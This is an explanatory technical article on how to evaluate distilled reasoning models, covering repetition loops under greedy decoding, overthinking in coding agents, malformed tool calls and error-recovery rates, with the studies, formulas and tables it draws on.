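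They call this pattern risk aversion. The model isn't weighing any risks, and the effect follows from the way training sets probabilities. Suppose the teacher's traces contain $n$ kinds of situation, all equally common, and each has its own correct next step. The teacher takes that step with probability $1-p$. With probability $p$ it takes an easy step that is available everywhere, such as restating the problem. Now suppose the student can't tell the situations apart. It has to use the same probabilities in all of them: $q_0$ for the easy step and $q_1,\dots,q_n$ for the hard ones. Its average training loss is

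$$\ell = -p\log q_0-\frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

Training lowers this loss as far as it can while the probabilities still sum to 1. At the minimum, the ratios $p/q_0$ and $\frac{1-p}{n}/q_i$ must all be equal, since otherwise the student could lower the loss by moving some probability from one step to another. The numerators sum to 1 and so do the denominators, so every ratio equals 1. This gives the result that Pipis and colleagues state as Proposition 3.1:

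$$q_0=p,\qquad q_i=\frac{1-p}{n}$$

With $p=0.3$ and $n=5$, the teacher takes the easy step with probability 0.3 and the correct step with probability 0.7. The student also gives the easy step 0.3, but it can't tell the correct step from four others, so it splits the 0.7 evenly and each of the five gets 0.14. Under greedy decoding, the teacher always takes the correct step, while the student always takes the easy one. If the easy step leads back to the same situation, the probabilities are the same and the student takes it again. Three lookalike steps are enough to cause this, because $0.7/3$ is less than 0.3. More training on the same traces wouldn't help unless it taught the student to tell the situations apart, because its loss is already as low as it can get without doing so.

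To test this in a real network, Pipis and colleagues trained a small, 85-million-parameter transformer (the type of network behind most language models) to find a path through a simple graph. From a start node, one edge leads to a root. Five branches, each four steps long, leave the root, and the goal is at the end of one. The prompt lists all the edges in shuffled order. The route divides only at the root, where the model has to work out which branch leads to the goal, and this is very hard for transformers to learn. The training examples were walks that moved one step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3.

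At temperature 0, the trained model reached the goal in 5.48% of tests, while picking a branch at random would succeed in 20%. Most of the time it moved back and forth between the start and the root. When Pipis and colleagues shortened the branches to two steps, the model could learn which branch was correct, and the loops disappeared.

The short branches also allowed a test of model size. With a larger set of node labels, a 12-layer model still never looped at temperature 0, but a 2-layer model returned from the root to the start about 10 times per walk, and a 1-layer model about 53 times. This fits the pattern among DeepSeek's students, but the proposition doesn't fully explain the looping, because the smaller models also gave the jump back to the start a probability above the correct 0.3.

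(These numbers replace those in the study's first version. A reader, Taehyun Kim, pointed out that the graph models had trained on padding tokens, which exist only to make sequences equally long. Pipis and colleagues retrained the models, which changed some results but not the main conclusions. The error didn't affect the AIME experiments.)

### When the same mistake comes back

A model can also loop when no step is hard to learn. On another AIME 2025 problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B had to count the arrangements of the digits 1 to 8 that are divisible by 22. It made a mistake about the last digit, reached a contradiction, noticed it and started again. It then repeated the mistake and reached the same contradiction several more times.

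Pipis and colleagues reproduced something similar on the graph. This time each training walk took one of the five branches at random, followed it to its end, and went back to the start if the goal wasn't there. A perfect student would give each branch a probability of 0.2. The trained model came close, but small errors made some branches slightly more probable than others, and greedy decoding always picks the most probable one.

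Those errors didn't vary randomly from visit to visit. If they had, the model would soon have tried another branch. The most probable branch was the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the root, compared with 20% expected by chance. The second most probable branch was the same on 60%. Greedy decoding never picks the second most probable branch, so the model can't simply have been copying its earlier choice. On average, it visited the branch it chose most often about 12 times per walk at temperature 0, and it found the goal in 44% of tests.

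A small change to the training walks removed these loops. Each branch that a walk had already visited lost 0.1 of its probability, which was divided among the unvisited branches. After one visit, the tried branch has a probability of 0.1 and each of the others 0.225, so an untried branch still ranks higher even if the model's estimates are off by 0.05. The retrained model never visited a branch twice under greedy decoding and always found the goal. This suggests that developers could reduce loops by choosing teacher traces that try something new after a failure, although Pipis and colleagues tested the change only on the graph.

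The two mechanisms can also combine. In a version with ten branches, the teacher took the correct branch with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong ones with probability 0.125. Suppose the student can't distinguish the branches until it has tried one and failed. It then recognises the failed branch and gives it the teacher's probability of 0.125, but splits the remaining 0.875 equally among the other nine, about 0.097 each. The failed branch is now the most probable, so greedy decoding takes it again. Pipis and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for the heavy looping they measured in this version, where accuracy at temperature 0 was 15%.

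### From the graph to real models

On the graph, a step is a single token, and the experimenters know which steps make progress and how likely the teacher is to take each one. In a real trace, a step can be a sentence or a page, and two different sentences can express the same step. Nobody knows how many wrong steps a 7B model confuses with the right one in a given proof, so the formula has no value for $n$. The experiment shows that both mechanisms can cause loops, but it doesn't measure what share of the loops each one causes in DeepSeek's students.

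The real traces only partly support the mechanisms. When Pipis and colleagues cut the student's response to the digit problem at its first contradiction and sampled continuations at temperature 0.7, the teacher corrected the mistake in 50 of 50 and the student in 19. This gap is much larger than the small errors of the second mechanism would produce. Later in the same response, the student got stuck checking a short list of sums it had already finished. The teacher also looped in all five greedy continuations from that point. The teacher may have similar weaknesses from its own training, or the student's confused text may have caused the loop.

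### Why a loop is hard to leave

Once a model has repeated a passage a few times, it becomes even more likely to repeat it again. In both AIME examples, the probability of the most likely next token rose towards 1 after the final loop began. This is a case of self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors. A model can learn this behavior from very little training data. When Pipis and colleagues replaced one in a thousand of the training graph walks with a pure loop, the average number of returns to the start at temperature 0.2 rose from about 6 to about 34.

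Chen and Wang measured how strong the effect is in eleven instruction-tuned and reasoning models, including DeepSeek's 7B student. They put up to 200 copies of a sentence in each model's context and recorded the probability of every token in the next copy. The product of these probabilities is the chance that the model repeats the sentence once more. If a sentence has 30 tokens, each with a probability of 0.999, the chance of one more copy is 97% and the chance of 20 more is 55%. That loop would probably end eventually, though perhaps not before the token limit.

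The usual sampling settings can make a loop permanent. With top-p at 0.95, if the loop's next token has a probability of 95% or more, it is the only candidate left, so the model can't leave the loop at that point. Chen and Wang call this a lock. With top-p at 0.9, 88% of the passages they tested on the 7B student were still locked over the last ten copies, compared with none without top-p. They forced the repetition, mostly with sentences from Wikipedia, so their results show how loops persist but not how often the student starts one.

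A lower temperature lets a token lock at a lower original probability. By Chen and Wang's formula, the settings DeepSeek used for its own tests (temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95) lock any token with an original probability above about 85% in software that applies the temperature before top-p. Those settings still make sense because they stop most loops from starting.

### What temperature can and can't fix

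At a temperature $T$ above 0, the software raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. In the example with $p=0.3$ and five lookalike hard steps, the easy step has a probability of 90% at temperature 0.2, about 48% at 0.5 and 30% at 1. The student therefore leaves the easy step much sooner at high temperatures, but its probabilities still don't distinguish the correct hard step from the other four.

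Pipis and colleagues measured how much this hurts performance on the graph with four-step branches, after adding some wrong turns to the training walks to teach the model to explore. At temperature 1, the model needed an average of 67.4 steps, while a perfect learner needed 24.6. It reached the goal within the step limit in about 72% of tests, while the teacher's walks almost always did. In the experiment where all branches were equally likely, the trained model and the teacher both needed about 30 steps, and the model found the goal about 99% of the time. Temperature is thus a much better remedy when the student's probabilities are nearly right than when they are badly wrong.

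The OpenThinker3 students seem closer to the first graph. Their loops largely disappear at higher temperatures, but their responses remain much longer than the teacher's. In the letter-pair problem, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 increased the number of student continuations with a key insight from 1 to 8 out of 50, while the teacher's count stayed above 30. Some of the extra length may also be overthinking, which can occur without a loop.

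Very high temperatures cause other errors. On the graph, the model began to choose edges that didn't exist. Duan and colleagues found that some digit loops persisted even at temperature 1, and warned that raising the temperature often makes reasoning less accurate.

### Repetition penalties

The simplest repetition penalty, called a presence penalty, subtracts a fixed amount $d$ from a token's score once the token is in the text. Chen and Wang show that a token with probability $q$ stays locked under top-p with threshold $\pi$ whenever

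$$\log\frac{q}{1-q}-d\ \ge\ \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

A fixed penalty therefore only raises the probability at which a lock sets in. With $\pi=0.9$, a penalty of 1 raises it to 0.961 and a penalty of 3 to 0.9945. In every model that Chen and Wang tested, the typical token in a loop had a probability of at least 0.997 after 200 copies, which is above both of these thresholds. DeepSeek's 7B student stayed locked on 79% of the passages with a presence penalty of 1.

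A penalty that grows with each repetition eventually breaks the loop, but it can also disrupt sound reasoning. DRY, which is popular among people who run models on their own computers, grows exponentially with the length of the text that the next token would repeat. It lowered accuracy on GSM8K and MATH problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, because derivations reuse the same expressions. Chen and Wang propose a penalty that depends on how many times a continuation has already occurred. Their penalty restored the lost accuracy on the two models they checked, and only one of 1,800 structured responses, such as tables and lists, looped to the token limit. It made the models worse at copying text on request, though less so than DRY did.

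Lazaridis and colleagues report similar damage to code. The standard penalty, which scales a token's score by a constant factor, reduced repetition in several cases when the factor was 1.15 or more. At 1.30, it broke code generation on the E4B model, and 22 of 30 attempts at one Rust program ran to the maximum length with steadily worse syntax. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* calls the penalty a band-aid. Changes in training can be more effective. *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* reports that Liquid AI used them to cut the loop rate of its small reasoning model from 15.74% to 0.36%.

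### Reporting a loop rate

A loop rate is hard to interpret without the sampling settings that produced it. When Qwen published language benchmark scores for its small model Qwen3.5-2B, it used a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95 and a presence penalty of 1.5. An evaluator who runs that model at temperature 0 without a penalty will probably see more loops than a user who copies Qwen's settings. Since anyone who downloads a model can change these settings in seconds, the rate at temperature 0 is mainly useful for diagnosis. The lowest loop rate the model can reach without losing accuracy is more relevant to misuse.

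The evaluator should therefore test several temperatures, including the recommended one, and report the loop rate, average length and accuracy at each, with the teacher's results for comparison if possible. A low loop rate alone can be misleading, because a higher temperature or a strong penalty may have replaced the loops with long, wrong answers. If the loops disappear and both length and accuracy approach the teacher's, the student's errors were probably small. If the responses stay much longer or less accurate than the teacher's, the loops came from a problem that changing the sampling settings doesn't fix.

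The accuracy score has to include responses that loop. Most models loop more on hard problems, so leaving these responses out would shift the test towards easier problems and make the model look better than it is. The evaluator should also count how many responses hit the token limit without looping, since some of these might have succeeded with a higher limit, and read a sample of the flagged responses, since some repetition is correct. For example, the decimal expansion of 1/7 repeats the same six digits forever, and a detector may flag it as a loop.

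All of these measurements come from single responses. In an agentic task, each tool result adds new text to the model's context, which could break a loop or, if the same error message keeps returning, strengthen it. Tool calls usually have to be in a structured format, and Chen and Wang's results suggest that this could make loops more likely. With default settings, Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of its responses to prompts for structured output such as JSON and 0% of its responses to prompts for prose. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 16% and 7%. A test built for long responses can also miss loops of actions, because an agent that repeats the same failed call ten times may use up its turns before reaching 20 repetitions.

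## Testing for overthinking

Researchers use "overthinking" to describe both a response that is far too long but contains no loop and an agent that keeps reasoning when it should open a file or run a test. A model can have either problem without the other, so they need separate tests. For example, a model that writes 10,000 tokens on a simple sum but uses its tools sensibly only wastes time. Another model might declare a bug fixed after only 200 tokens without running the tests, relying on its own prediction when it could have checked the result.

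### Measuring length and measuring inaction

To measure needless length, an evaluator can take a correct response, cut its reasoning trace at regular intervals and make the model answer immediately from each cut. Suppose the full trace has $L$ tokens, and the model answers correctly from every cut at or after token $L^*$. The needless share of the trace is then

$$W=1-\frac{L^*}{L}$$

A model that writes 8,000 tokens but could have answered from token 2,000 has a needless share of 75%. This somewhat overstates the waste, because the answer was still unconfirmed at token 2,000 and some checking is worthwhile. The share is more informative when compared with another model's on the same problems. Wrong answers have no $L^*$, so the evaluator should report their length separately.

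Most of the evidence that a model is reasoning in place of acting is in the harness's log. The evaluator can count the tokens before the first tool call, the calls per task, the turns in which the model issues several dependent actions without waiting for a result, and the runs that end without a check of the last change. In the calendar example, a model that made the correct edit at turn 5 and stopped there would still add to the last count. These counts are objective and easy to collect, but they don't show whether the model was planning usefully or stalling. A person or another model has to read the run to judge that.

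### The overthinking score

In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, as a judge to score each run from 0 to 10 for overthinking. They define overthinking as relying too much on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. A score of 3 or lower means that the agent always interacts with its environment, and a score of 8 or higher means that it relies entirely on its own reasoning. They instructed the judge to look for long plans with little action, several actions at once after a setback, and runs that the agent ends based on its own prediction. The instructions avoided the word "overthinking", which might have prompted the judge to apply its own definition, and the judge had no information about whether a run had succeeded.

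Under these instructions, an agent that keeps applying the same failed fix gets a perfect score of 0, as long as it waits for the error message each time. This matters a lot for distilled models, so the evaluator needs to count repeated actions separately to catch one stuck in a loop.

To validate the score, four experts rated 20 randomly selected runs. Cuadron and colleagues compared the average ratings for four models and found a rank correlation of 0.8 between the experts and the judge. With only four models, this means the two rankings differed by one swap of neighbours, and two random rankings would agree at least that well one time in six. The experts' averages lay between roughly 3 and 9, while the judge's lay between 0 and 4. The score may be good enough to rank models roughly, but this is weak evidence that any particular value is meaningful. None of the four models was a DeepSeek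 student, and one was Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself.

### DeepSeek's students on software tasks

The runs came from SWE-bench Verified, the set of real programming issues, with a harness called OpenHands. Cuadron and colleagues tested 19 models and give the number of runs as 4,018 in their abstract and 3,908 in their results. Models with higher average scores resolved fewer issues. Among reasoning models, each extra point went with a resolution rate about 8 percentage points lower, and among ordinary models the drop was about 16 points. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and ordinary models 2.2. (The introduction describes the first figure as nearly three times the second, but it is about 1.6 times.)

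To test the effect of size, they compared DeepSeek's 7B, 14B and 32B students with ordinary Qwen2.5 models of the same sizes. The students averaged 6.7 and the ordinary models 5.0. Scores rose in both families as the models got smaller, and at 7B and 14B the student and the ordinary model were close. The 14B student started from Qwen2.5-14B, so that pair comes close to the before-and-after comparison that ACBench lacked. At that size, training on traces seems to have added little to the ordinary model's existing tendency to overthink. The study also lists the 1.5B student but leaves it out of this comparison, and its plot of resolution rates includes only the 32B student, so it doesn't show how many issues the smaller students resolved.

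The students probably didn't copy overthinking from their teacher, because DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same as DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model. Learning to write long traces doesn't always raise the overthinking score. The reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 2.28, and the non-reasoning Qwen2.5-32B scored 2.31.

The format of the tool calls made a bigger difference. When OpenAI's o1 used built-in function calling instead of writing its calls as text, with the same reasoning setting, its overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05 and its resolution rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7%. Cuadron and colleagues doubt that built-in calling explains the whole improvement, because it raised o1's result only from 36% to 41% on a separate test of multi-turn tool use. They list DeepSeek's students as having no built-in function calling, so part of the students' high scores may come from malformed calls rather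 than a tendency to reason instead of acting.

### Choosing the run with the lower score

In the study's best-known result, choosing runs by their overthinking score improved performance by almost 30% and cut computing costs by 43%. Both figures come from o1, which has settings for high and low reasoning effort. Cuadron and colleagues ran it several times on each issue at low effort and kept the run with the lowest overthinking score.

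| Method | Issues resolved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One low-effort run | 21.0% | $400 |
| Best-scoring of two low-effort runs | 27.3% | $800 |
| Best-scoring of three low-effort runs | 30.3% | $1,200 |
| One high-effort run | 29.1% | $1,400 |

The two headline figures have different baselines. The 30% gain is relative to one low-effort run, which cost half as much, while the 43% saving is relative to the high-effort run, which resolved slightly more issues. Three low-effort runs resolved more issues than the high-effort run, but cost only 14% less. These figures exclude the cost of running the judge.

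The score is clearly informative, though. A perfect judge choosing between two runs would have reached 32.0%, and choosing by overthinking score achieved a little over half of that possible gain. Adding a fourth run did not improve the result further. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 99 or 100 issues. If that was the size, the second run added only about six resolved issues.

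### Whether overthinking causes the failures

The correlation across models is weak evidence that overthinking causes failure. Small models overthink more and resolve fewer issues, but they would resolve fewer issues for many other reasons. Failure may also cause overthinking. Cuadron and colleagues suggest that small models fall back on their own reasoning after repeated failures in the environment. The overthinking score also partly measures failure, because an agent that gives up after predicting that it can't solve an issue gets at least an 8.

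Choosing between runs gives better evidence, because it compares runs by the same model on the same issue. But a run that went wrong early for some other reason could also end in long plans and a premature exit. To test for a cause, an evaluator has to change the reasoning and keep everything else fixed. For example, the evaluator could copy a run just before the agent finishes without checking, let half of the copies finish, and make the other half run the tests first. If the copies that run the tests succeed more often, the missing check was causing failures.

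Experiments that vary the amount of reasoning don't show that less is always better. o1's average overthinking score was higher at low effort (2.77) than at high effort (2.43). (The study's text says 35% higher, but the averages give 14%.) In *OccuBench* (2026), which tests agents on professional tasks in simulated environments, GPT-5.2 scored 54.7% without reasoning and 82.2% at its highest effort. Claude Opus 4.6 gained only 3.6 points between its low and maximum settings. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found that at higher effort, agents can spend a smaller share of their reasoning on drawing conclusions from what they already have, and more on retrieving information, interpreting results and recovering from errors. Agents can also reason at length and act often in the same run. In *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026), the runs classed as over-reasoning used more tokens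 and made more tool calls, without a proportional improvement in results.

Reasoning sometimes prevents a model from acting. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases where an orchestrator, a model that chooses which tools to call, did worse with its thinking mode on. In one, it worked through a computation in its trace and gave a confident wrong answer, but with thinking off it used the code tool correctly. In another, it concluded that an online document was inaccessible and never tried to search for it. Thinking probably caused these failures, but the examples were selected, so they don't show how often this happens.

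### When long-trace models stop calling tools

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, observed tool avoidance while training Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a small model already trained to write long traces. They gave it a code interpreter and trained it further with reinforcement learning on problems that need a lot of reasoning. The model was accurate from the start but hardly used the interpreter, and its average number of calls fell to about zero during training, even though the reward included a small bonus for each call. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model produces, and this model rarely called the interpreter.

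A model that can solve a competition problem without code loses nothing by avoiding the tool. Yu and colleagues note that long-trace models do use search engines when a question requires knowledge they lack. Avoiding tools is riskier in a task like the calendar example, where the model can reason its way to a plausible fix but only a test run shows whether it works. An evaluator should therefore include tasks that seem solvable by reasoning alone but depend on a fact that only a tool can supply.

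Further training corrected the avoidance. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on complete recordings of problem-solving with tools, drawn from a set of about 3,000, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. The model then used the interpreter and could still reason at length, but it performed only about as well as models that had started from ordinary instruction-tuned versions. The researchers think it lost its head start because it had to unlearn old habits while learning new ones. They tested only one 4B long-trace model, mainly on mathematics, so other distilled models might keep more of an advantage.

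A long trace before a tool call is not necessarily overthinking. The best agents in the same study reasoned at length and then made a few well-chosen calls, more than 70% of which succeeded. Weaker agents reasoned briefly and called tools often, with a much lower success rate. An evaluator who counted only the tokens before each call would wrongly conclude that the best agents overthink the most.

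### Long traces and small students

Small students may also overthink because their training examples were too long for them. A long trace contains false starts, doubts and changes of direction, and a student has to learn when each is appropriate. If it can't, it may learn only the wording of doubt. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of this in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, where the tokens whose ranking changed most in training were mainly stylistic, such as "wait" and "But".

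Li and colleagues trained ten students of different sizes on solutions to problems from the MATH training set. In one comparison, the students learned from either the long traces of QwQ-32B-Preview or the short solutions of the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In the other, the teacher was either a 72B or a 3B Qwen model. They kept only problems that both teachers in a pair had solved. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests.

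| Student | Long traces | Short traces | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
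| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

All five students with up to 3 billion parameters did better when trained on short traces, and all five larger ones did better when trained on long traces. Only the three smallest students did worse with the large teacher. Some of these gaps are fragile. For Qwen2.5-3B, two AIME problems account for 1.3 of the 3.1 points between long and short traces. The researchers also tested with greedy decoding, and one student they describe repeated its thoughts and failed to stop. A higher temperature might have narrowed the gap.

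The proposed remedy, Mix-Long, uses one long trace for every four short ones. It raised Qwen2.5-3B's score to 45.9, higher than training on either kind of trace alone. Responses averaged 3,385 tokens after training on long traces, 576 after short ones and 1,249 after the mixture. The student trained on long traces wrote nearly six times as much as the one trained on short traces but scored lower.

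The number of training traces may matter as much as their length. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on between 8,000 and 220,000 long traces. According to a later summary by Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, small students got much worse after training on even a little of this data, and only the larger ones fully recovered when trained on more. A single small training set can't show whether a student is unable to learn from long traces or has seen too few, so it is useful to vary the number of traces.

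Results from DeepSeek's 1.5B student suggest that the number of traces can make a large difference. It solves 28.9% of AIME 2024 problems, while the Qwen2.5-3B student that Li and colleagues trained on long traces solved one of the 30 (3.3%). DeepSeek used about 150 times as many samples, but it also started from a model specialised in mathematics and used better decoding settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of data. Li and colleagues found that mathematics specialists had less trouble with long traces than general models of the same size. Still, a model with 1.5 billion parameters can evidently learn something useful from long traces.

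### Comparing students with their untrained versions

*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeated the Qwen experiments with the same data and code but also tested each student before distillation. In most cases, distillation had made the student worse, so the original comparison mostly measured which traces did less damage. It still shows that the kind of trace matters when the problems are the same, but not that training on short traces is a good way to improve a small model.

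Kajitsuka and colleagues also found a problem with the mixing remedy. The original code used larger batches for mixtures, so students trained on them received only a tenth as many weight updates. When they trained a 7B student with the same batch size throughout, the large teacher's solutions alone worked at least as well as a mix of solutions from large and small teachers. They didn't repeat the test with a 3B student and mixed trace lengths. Mix-Long may still help, but some of its benefit could come from the fewer weight updates.

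For a more practical test, the researchers chose 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles such as sorting words and tracking swapped objects. The teachers did much better than the students on these tasks, so the students had something to learn. Each student trained on every puzzle its teacher had solved. Averaged over students from 0.5B to 7B, accuracy was 69.1% with long traces and 68.1% with short ones. When the researchers kept only puzzles that both teachers had solved, accuracy was still higher with long traces, at 66.1% compared with 64.9%.

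The effect of teacher size was less clear. The smallest students did better with the smaller teacher on eight of the 11 tasks where distillation worked reliably, but the overall averages were almost equal, at 67.5% for the smaller teacher and 68.0% for the larger. A much stronger teacher helped on tasks where it solved many more of the training puzzles, mainly because this gave the student more examples. Most of these results come from single training runs and about 100 test questions per task, so small differences on individual tasks mean little.

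Whether a small student learns from long traces can depend more on the task than on the student's size. On an arithmetic task, the 0.5B student scored 27% before training, 62% after training on short traces and 83% after training on long ones. On an object-counting task, the same model's score fell from 48% to 43% after short traces and to 26% after long ones.

Kim and colleagues tested even smaller students, of at most 1 billion parameters. They blended the weights of a reasoning model and a short-answer model in different proportions to make teachers whose responses ranged from long to short. Across three such pairs of models, six proportions and three students, the trained student did worse than its untrained version in 41 of 54 cases. On 200 MATH problems, the untrained students averaged 26.9% with 813 tokens per response. They averaged 13.9% with 4,820 tokens after training on the longest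 traces, and 24.3% with 1,218 tokens after training on the shortest. Long traces were worse than short ones, as Li and colleagues found, but on average neither was better than no training, as Kajitsuka and colleagues found on similar data.

Much of the loss came from responses that never finished. Students trained on the longest traces looped in 14% to 80% of their responses, depending on the combination. Kim and colleagues then removed the part of the weight change shared by students of verbose teachers, which by one measure made up 47% to 72% of the change. Responses shrank to 1,075 tokens and accuracy rose to 24.7%, while simply cutting responses off at that length gave only 16.0%. The edit may have worked largely by undoing the training. For two of the three pairs of models, it brought students to within 1.3 points of their untrained accuracy, and no edit raised the overall average above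 the untrained level. Kim and colleagues used about 1,000 to 2,300 training problems, so their students may be at the low point that Luo and colleagues described.

The experiments by Li and colleagues, Kajitsuka and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues all use problems that end with a single answer. They give direct evidence about needless length, but they don't show whether a small student model trained on shorter traces would also run the tests sooner.

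## Testing tool calls and recovery from errors

A model that uses its tools instead of reasoning around them can still fail in several ways. A benchmark's success rate lumps these together, although a user could fix some of them in minutes. If a model fails the calendar task, the log might show any of the following:

1. The model writes a call that the harness can't read, for example with a missing bracket.
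2. The call is readable but wrong. It names the wrong tool or the wrong file.
3. The tool fails or returns a wrong result, and the model carries on as if nothing had happened.
4. The model remarks on the problem but doesn't change its plan.
5. The model sends the same failed call again.

A program can count unreadable calls from the harness's log and find wrong ones by comparing them with a reference solution. To count unnoticed faults, the evaluator has to know where the faults are, which is easiest if the evaluator planted them. The evaluator can detect the last two failures by comparing the failed call with the model's next action. Each failure rate should include only the cases that reached the stage where that failure could occur. Otherwise, a model that rarely writes a readable call will seem to miss very few faults.

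Larger models fail in these ways too. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 runs by three models with 32 to 671 billion parameters, all with thinking switched off. He found malformed calls, loops, inconsistent recovery from errors, and models that guessed the layout of a database instead of looking it up. DeepSeek V3.1 did much better than the older V3, which has the same architecture, and Roig credits the additional reinforcement learning. Training seems to matter a lot, even when model size is fixed.

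### Calls the harness can't read

When a tool call is malformed, the software may be responsible rather than the model. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) ran the same small models in several inference engines, the programs that load a model's weights and generate its text. The chat template for Qwen2.5-7B showed an example tool call in doubled braces, and the model copied them. The researchers' own engine read none of the calls in 1,734 replies, while another engine, llama.cpp, could read them.

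Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite problem. In each of three widely used engines, 120 to 137 of the model's runs ended in an error because the engine couldn't parse its tool calls or rejected its conversation history. Its average score in those engines was 0.34 to 0.41, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 in the researchers' engine. The engines stored the weights at somewhat different precision, but that can't explain so large a gap. An evaluator who had tried only one of those three engines would have concluded that the model was bad at using tools.

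Some malformed calls do come from the model. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), DeepSeek-R1 wrote a tool call as ordinary text in an average of 1.8 turns per trial, and the harness never ran those calls. But a user could write a more lenient parser that finds them, so evaluators should try one before counting the calls as failures.

### The error recovery rate

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, define the error recovery rate as the probability that a model eventually succeeds, given that at least one of its calls has produced an error:

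$$r=\frac{\text{tasks finished after at least one error}}{\text{tasks with at least one error}}$$

In the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL v4), a model handles a series of requests with simulated tools, such as a file system. It can retry up to 20 times after an error. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 recovered in more than 50% of cases, and Qwen3-8B in only about 20%.

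Qwen3-8B is itself a distilled model. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes two stages of distillation. The model first trained on the outputs of larger models, then went through on-policy distillation, in which it practiced on its own text with Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B as the teacher. DeepSeek's distilled models never had this second stage. Even with it, Qwen3-8B recovers badly from tool errors. The comparison with Claude doesn't show that distillation caused this, because the two models also differ in size and in nearly everything else about their training.

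One test task shows how a retry loop starts. The user asks the model to move a log file into a new archive folder and then search it for a keyword. Qwen3-8B sends three commands at once: enter the workspace folder, create the archive folder and move the file. The archive folder already exists, so the second command fails, but the other two succeed. The model then tries to enter the workspace folder again, although it is already there, and gets a new error. It keeps sending invalid commands until the conversation breaks down, even though the file has already been moved. The original error was harmless, and the loop started because the model didn't keep track of which commands had worked.

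The recovery rate can be misleading if an evaluator reports it alone, because different models make errors on different tasks. Suppose a test has 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones. Model A finishes all the easy tasks without an error, makes errors on all the hard ones and recovers on 10 of them, so its recovery rate is 25%. Model B makes errors on every task and recovers on 45 easy and 10 hard ones, so its recovery rate is 55%. Model B's recovery rate is more than twice model A's, but it finishes only 55 tasks, while model A finishes 70. The evaluator should therefore also report the overall success rate and the share of tasks with an error.

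The rate also leaves out mistakes that produce no error message. If a model deletes the wrong file and the tool confirms the deletion, nothing in the log counts as an error. *Recoverability Has a Law* (Vuddanti and Chittiprolu, 2026) defines "recovery rate" differently, as the share of all runs that succeed, so its figures aren't comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues.

### Training on the model's own errors

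Zhang and colleagues also tried to improve recovery through training. They started from GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model makes several attempts at a problem and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If every attempt fails with the same score, the model learns nothing. Even when some succeed, training makes the failed call less likely but doesn't teach the model what to do after a call fails.

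The Fission-GRPO training method takes a failed attempt, adds an error message, has the model make several new attempts from that point, and reinforces the best ones. The model therefore practises recovering from mistakes it has just made, whereas a fixed set of recorded errors may no longer match its mistakes once it has changed. A fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-32B writes most of the error messages. It receives the correct call with instructions not to reveal it, and two people who checked 100 messages judged that 96% followed those instructions.

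The accuracies on BFCL v4 Multi-Turn were as follows:

| Model | Before training | After GRPO | After Fission-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7.80% | 17.12% | 20.38% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.37% | 36.38% | 40.87% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.75% | 42.75% | 46.75% |

Compared with ordinary GRPO, Fission-GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's error recovery rate by 5.7 percentage points and its accuracy from 42.75% to 46.75%. Accuracy rose by 18 points in total from the model before training, and ordinary GRPO accounted for 14 of them. The training set had only 630 examples. The total gain matters most for assessing misuse, because it shows how far the original model's score was below what it could reach with training.

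The extra gain from practising recovery is less certain. The category scores come in steps of half a point, which suggests about 800 tasks in total and a standard error of nearly two points for each overall score. When Zhang and colleagues gave Fission-GRPO and GRPO the same number of training updates, Fission-GRPO led by 5.0 points in one comparison and 2.4 in another. Still, it beat GRPO at all three model sizes, which probably wouldn't happen by chance alone.

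The training examples imitated the style of BFCL, so part of the improvement could come from familiarity with the test. But Qwen3-8B also improved by between 4 and 17 points in five settings from two other benchmarks, TAU-Bench and TAU2-Bench, which use different tools and simulated customers. In the log-file task, the trained model searched for the file, moved to its folder and finished the job.

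### Explicit and silent faults

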